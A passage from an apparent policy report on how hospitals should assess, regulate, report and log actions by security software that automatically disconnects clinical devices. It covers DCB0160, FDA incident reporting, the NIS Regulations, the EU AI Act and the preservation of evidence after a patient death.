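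DCB0160 may still cover the systems that the software can disconnect. A hospital that assesses the clinical risks of its patient-record system should consider how staff would cope if security software cut that system off. The position is less clear for medical devices. NHS Digital gives a dosing algorithm inside an infusion pump as an example of something DCB0160 does not cover. For a device connected to the hospital's network, it says only that the hospital may wish to consider IEC 80001-1. However, NHS England's *Guidance for procuring and deploying connected medical devices* recommends DCB0160 for working out responsibilities for health IT systems, and includes connected medical devices among them. It adds that the standard gives no advice on the technical side of cyber security. A hospital could therefore find official support for assessing the intensive care workstation under DCB0160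 or for leaving it out, but assessing it would be safer.

Official descriptions of DCB0160's legal force also differ. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* calls it legally required. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* states more exactly that health bodies must "have regard to" the current version. A legal change that took effect in July 2025 allows a stricter duty to comply, and another in February 2026 allows that duty to cover IT providers too. NHS England expects future versions to use these powers.

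That revision would be a natural place to settle the question. A consultation on it closed on September 11, 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. Before the consultation, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety specialists. The groups said guidance was missing on AI governance and on complex interactions between systems, both of which automatic isolation involves. They also supported stricter requirements for high-risk uses and more flexibility elsewhere. A revised standard could require an assessment before software is allowed to disconnect clinical devices, without requiring one for every office computer.

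A hospital that decides to make an assessment will find little official guidance on how to do it. *Consideration of Cybersecurity Risks in the Benefit-Risk Analysis of Medical Devices* (Freyer, Jahed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 34 regulations, standards and guidance documents. Of these, 23 discussed cyber risks together with weighing a device's benefits and risks, but only eight gave examples or methods. The review covers device approval rather than the running of hospital networks, where a hospital would also have to account for staffing and ward layout.

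In the United States, an FDA rule (21 CFR Part 803) requires a hospital to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days of learning that a medical device may have caused or contributed to it. The hospital must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it does not know who made the device. The rule covers user error as well as device faults, so a missed alarm on a disconnected monitor could be reportable even if the monitor worked as designed. But hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that injured nobody. Security software is not normally a medical device, so its maker would have no similar duty to report.

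Near misses can therefore go unreported. Jung and Son (2026), in *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, found the same pattern in ten official documents from South Korea, the United States and the European Union. Safety reporting largely depends on harm to a patient, while organisations often handle vulnerabilities and security near misses through a separate process. They also point out that databases of device incidents use broad codes such as "computer software problem", so even a reported isolation might be hard to find.

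In England, designated health operators have a separate duty to report serious network incidents within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, according to *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018*, a guide from the Department of Health and Social Care. Whether an incident is serious enough to report depends on how many users it affects, how long it lasts and the area it covers. Mistakenly isolating one workstation would probably not qualify, but a faulty detection rule that disconnected monitors across several hospitals might.

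The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, including some that serve as safety components. Recital 55 states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. However, the recital concerns critical infrastructure such as road traffic, water, energy and digital networks, and recitals help interpret a law but do not create duties. Recital 55 therefore does not settle how the Act treats cybersecurity components in medical devices.

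The Act has a separate route for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, a category that includes many medical devices. A hospital's general security software would not normally be a component of the monitor it disconnects, so it would probably fall outside this route too. Automatic isolation that a manufacturer built into the monitor could be covered, because the Act's general definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers health. For high-risk systems, the Act requires effective human oversight and warns that people tend to rely too much on automated output. Hospitals could voluntarily apply those requirements to isolation software that the Act does not classify as high-risk.

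### What a record of each action must contain

An inquiry into a patient's death would have to connect events on the network with events at the bedside. The security log alone cannot do this, and nor can the patient's chart. For each automatic action, the hospital should keep:

- the device's identity, location and role, as the software understood them and as they really were
- the evidence behind the alert, the software's confidence, and the versions of the software and rule it used
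- the exact action, including which connections it cut and which it left
- the times of the alert, decision, action, release and full recovery of the clinical application
- every message and call, with the time and whether anyone answered
- the name of anyone who approved, vetoed, reviewed or reversed the action, and what that person could see
- whether a patient was relying on the device, which fallback staff used and when it began
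- any missed alarm, delayed treatment, wrong dose or injury
- the final judgement on whether the alert was true, and who made it

All the clocks have to agree. If the monitor's clock is four minutes behind the security console's, an investigator might conclude that a patient's heart stopped before the screen went dark when it stopped afterwards. The hospital should also store the log where neither the isolation software nor an intruder can change it. Patient details can stay in the clinical record, linked to the log by a reference number, so that an outside security centre receives only the medical information it needs.

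Staff are unlikely to fill in a long form. Clinicians at the London workshop told Straw and colleagues that they did not have time to report device problems. The software could record most of the technical items automatically, so the nurse would only have to report whether anyone was relying on the device and whether anything went wrong. Staff at the Istituto Nazionale Tumori have to track what happens during downtime and reconcile it with the electronic system afterwards, when they could also add this information.

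The device may also be evidence. One workshop participant described a 35-year-old woman with diabetes who died unexpectedly while using an insulin pump. The clinician asked the coroner whether the pump had contributed, but the woman's husband had thrown it away and nobody had examined it. After a death that might involve an isolation, the hospital should keep the device and copy its memory before anyone resets it, updates it or puts it back into use.
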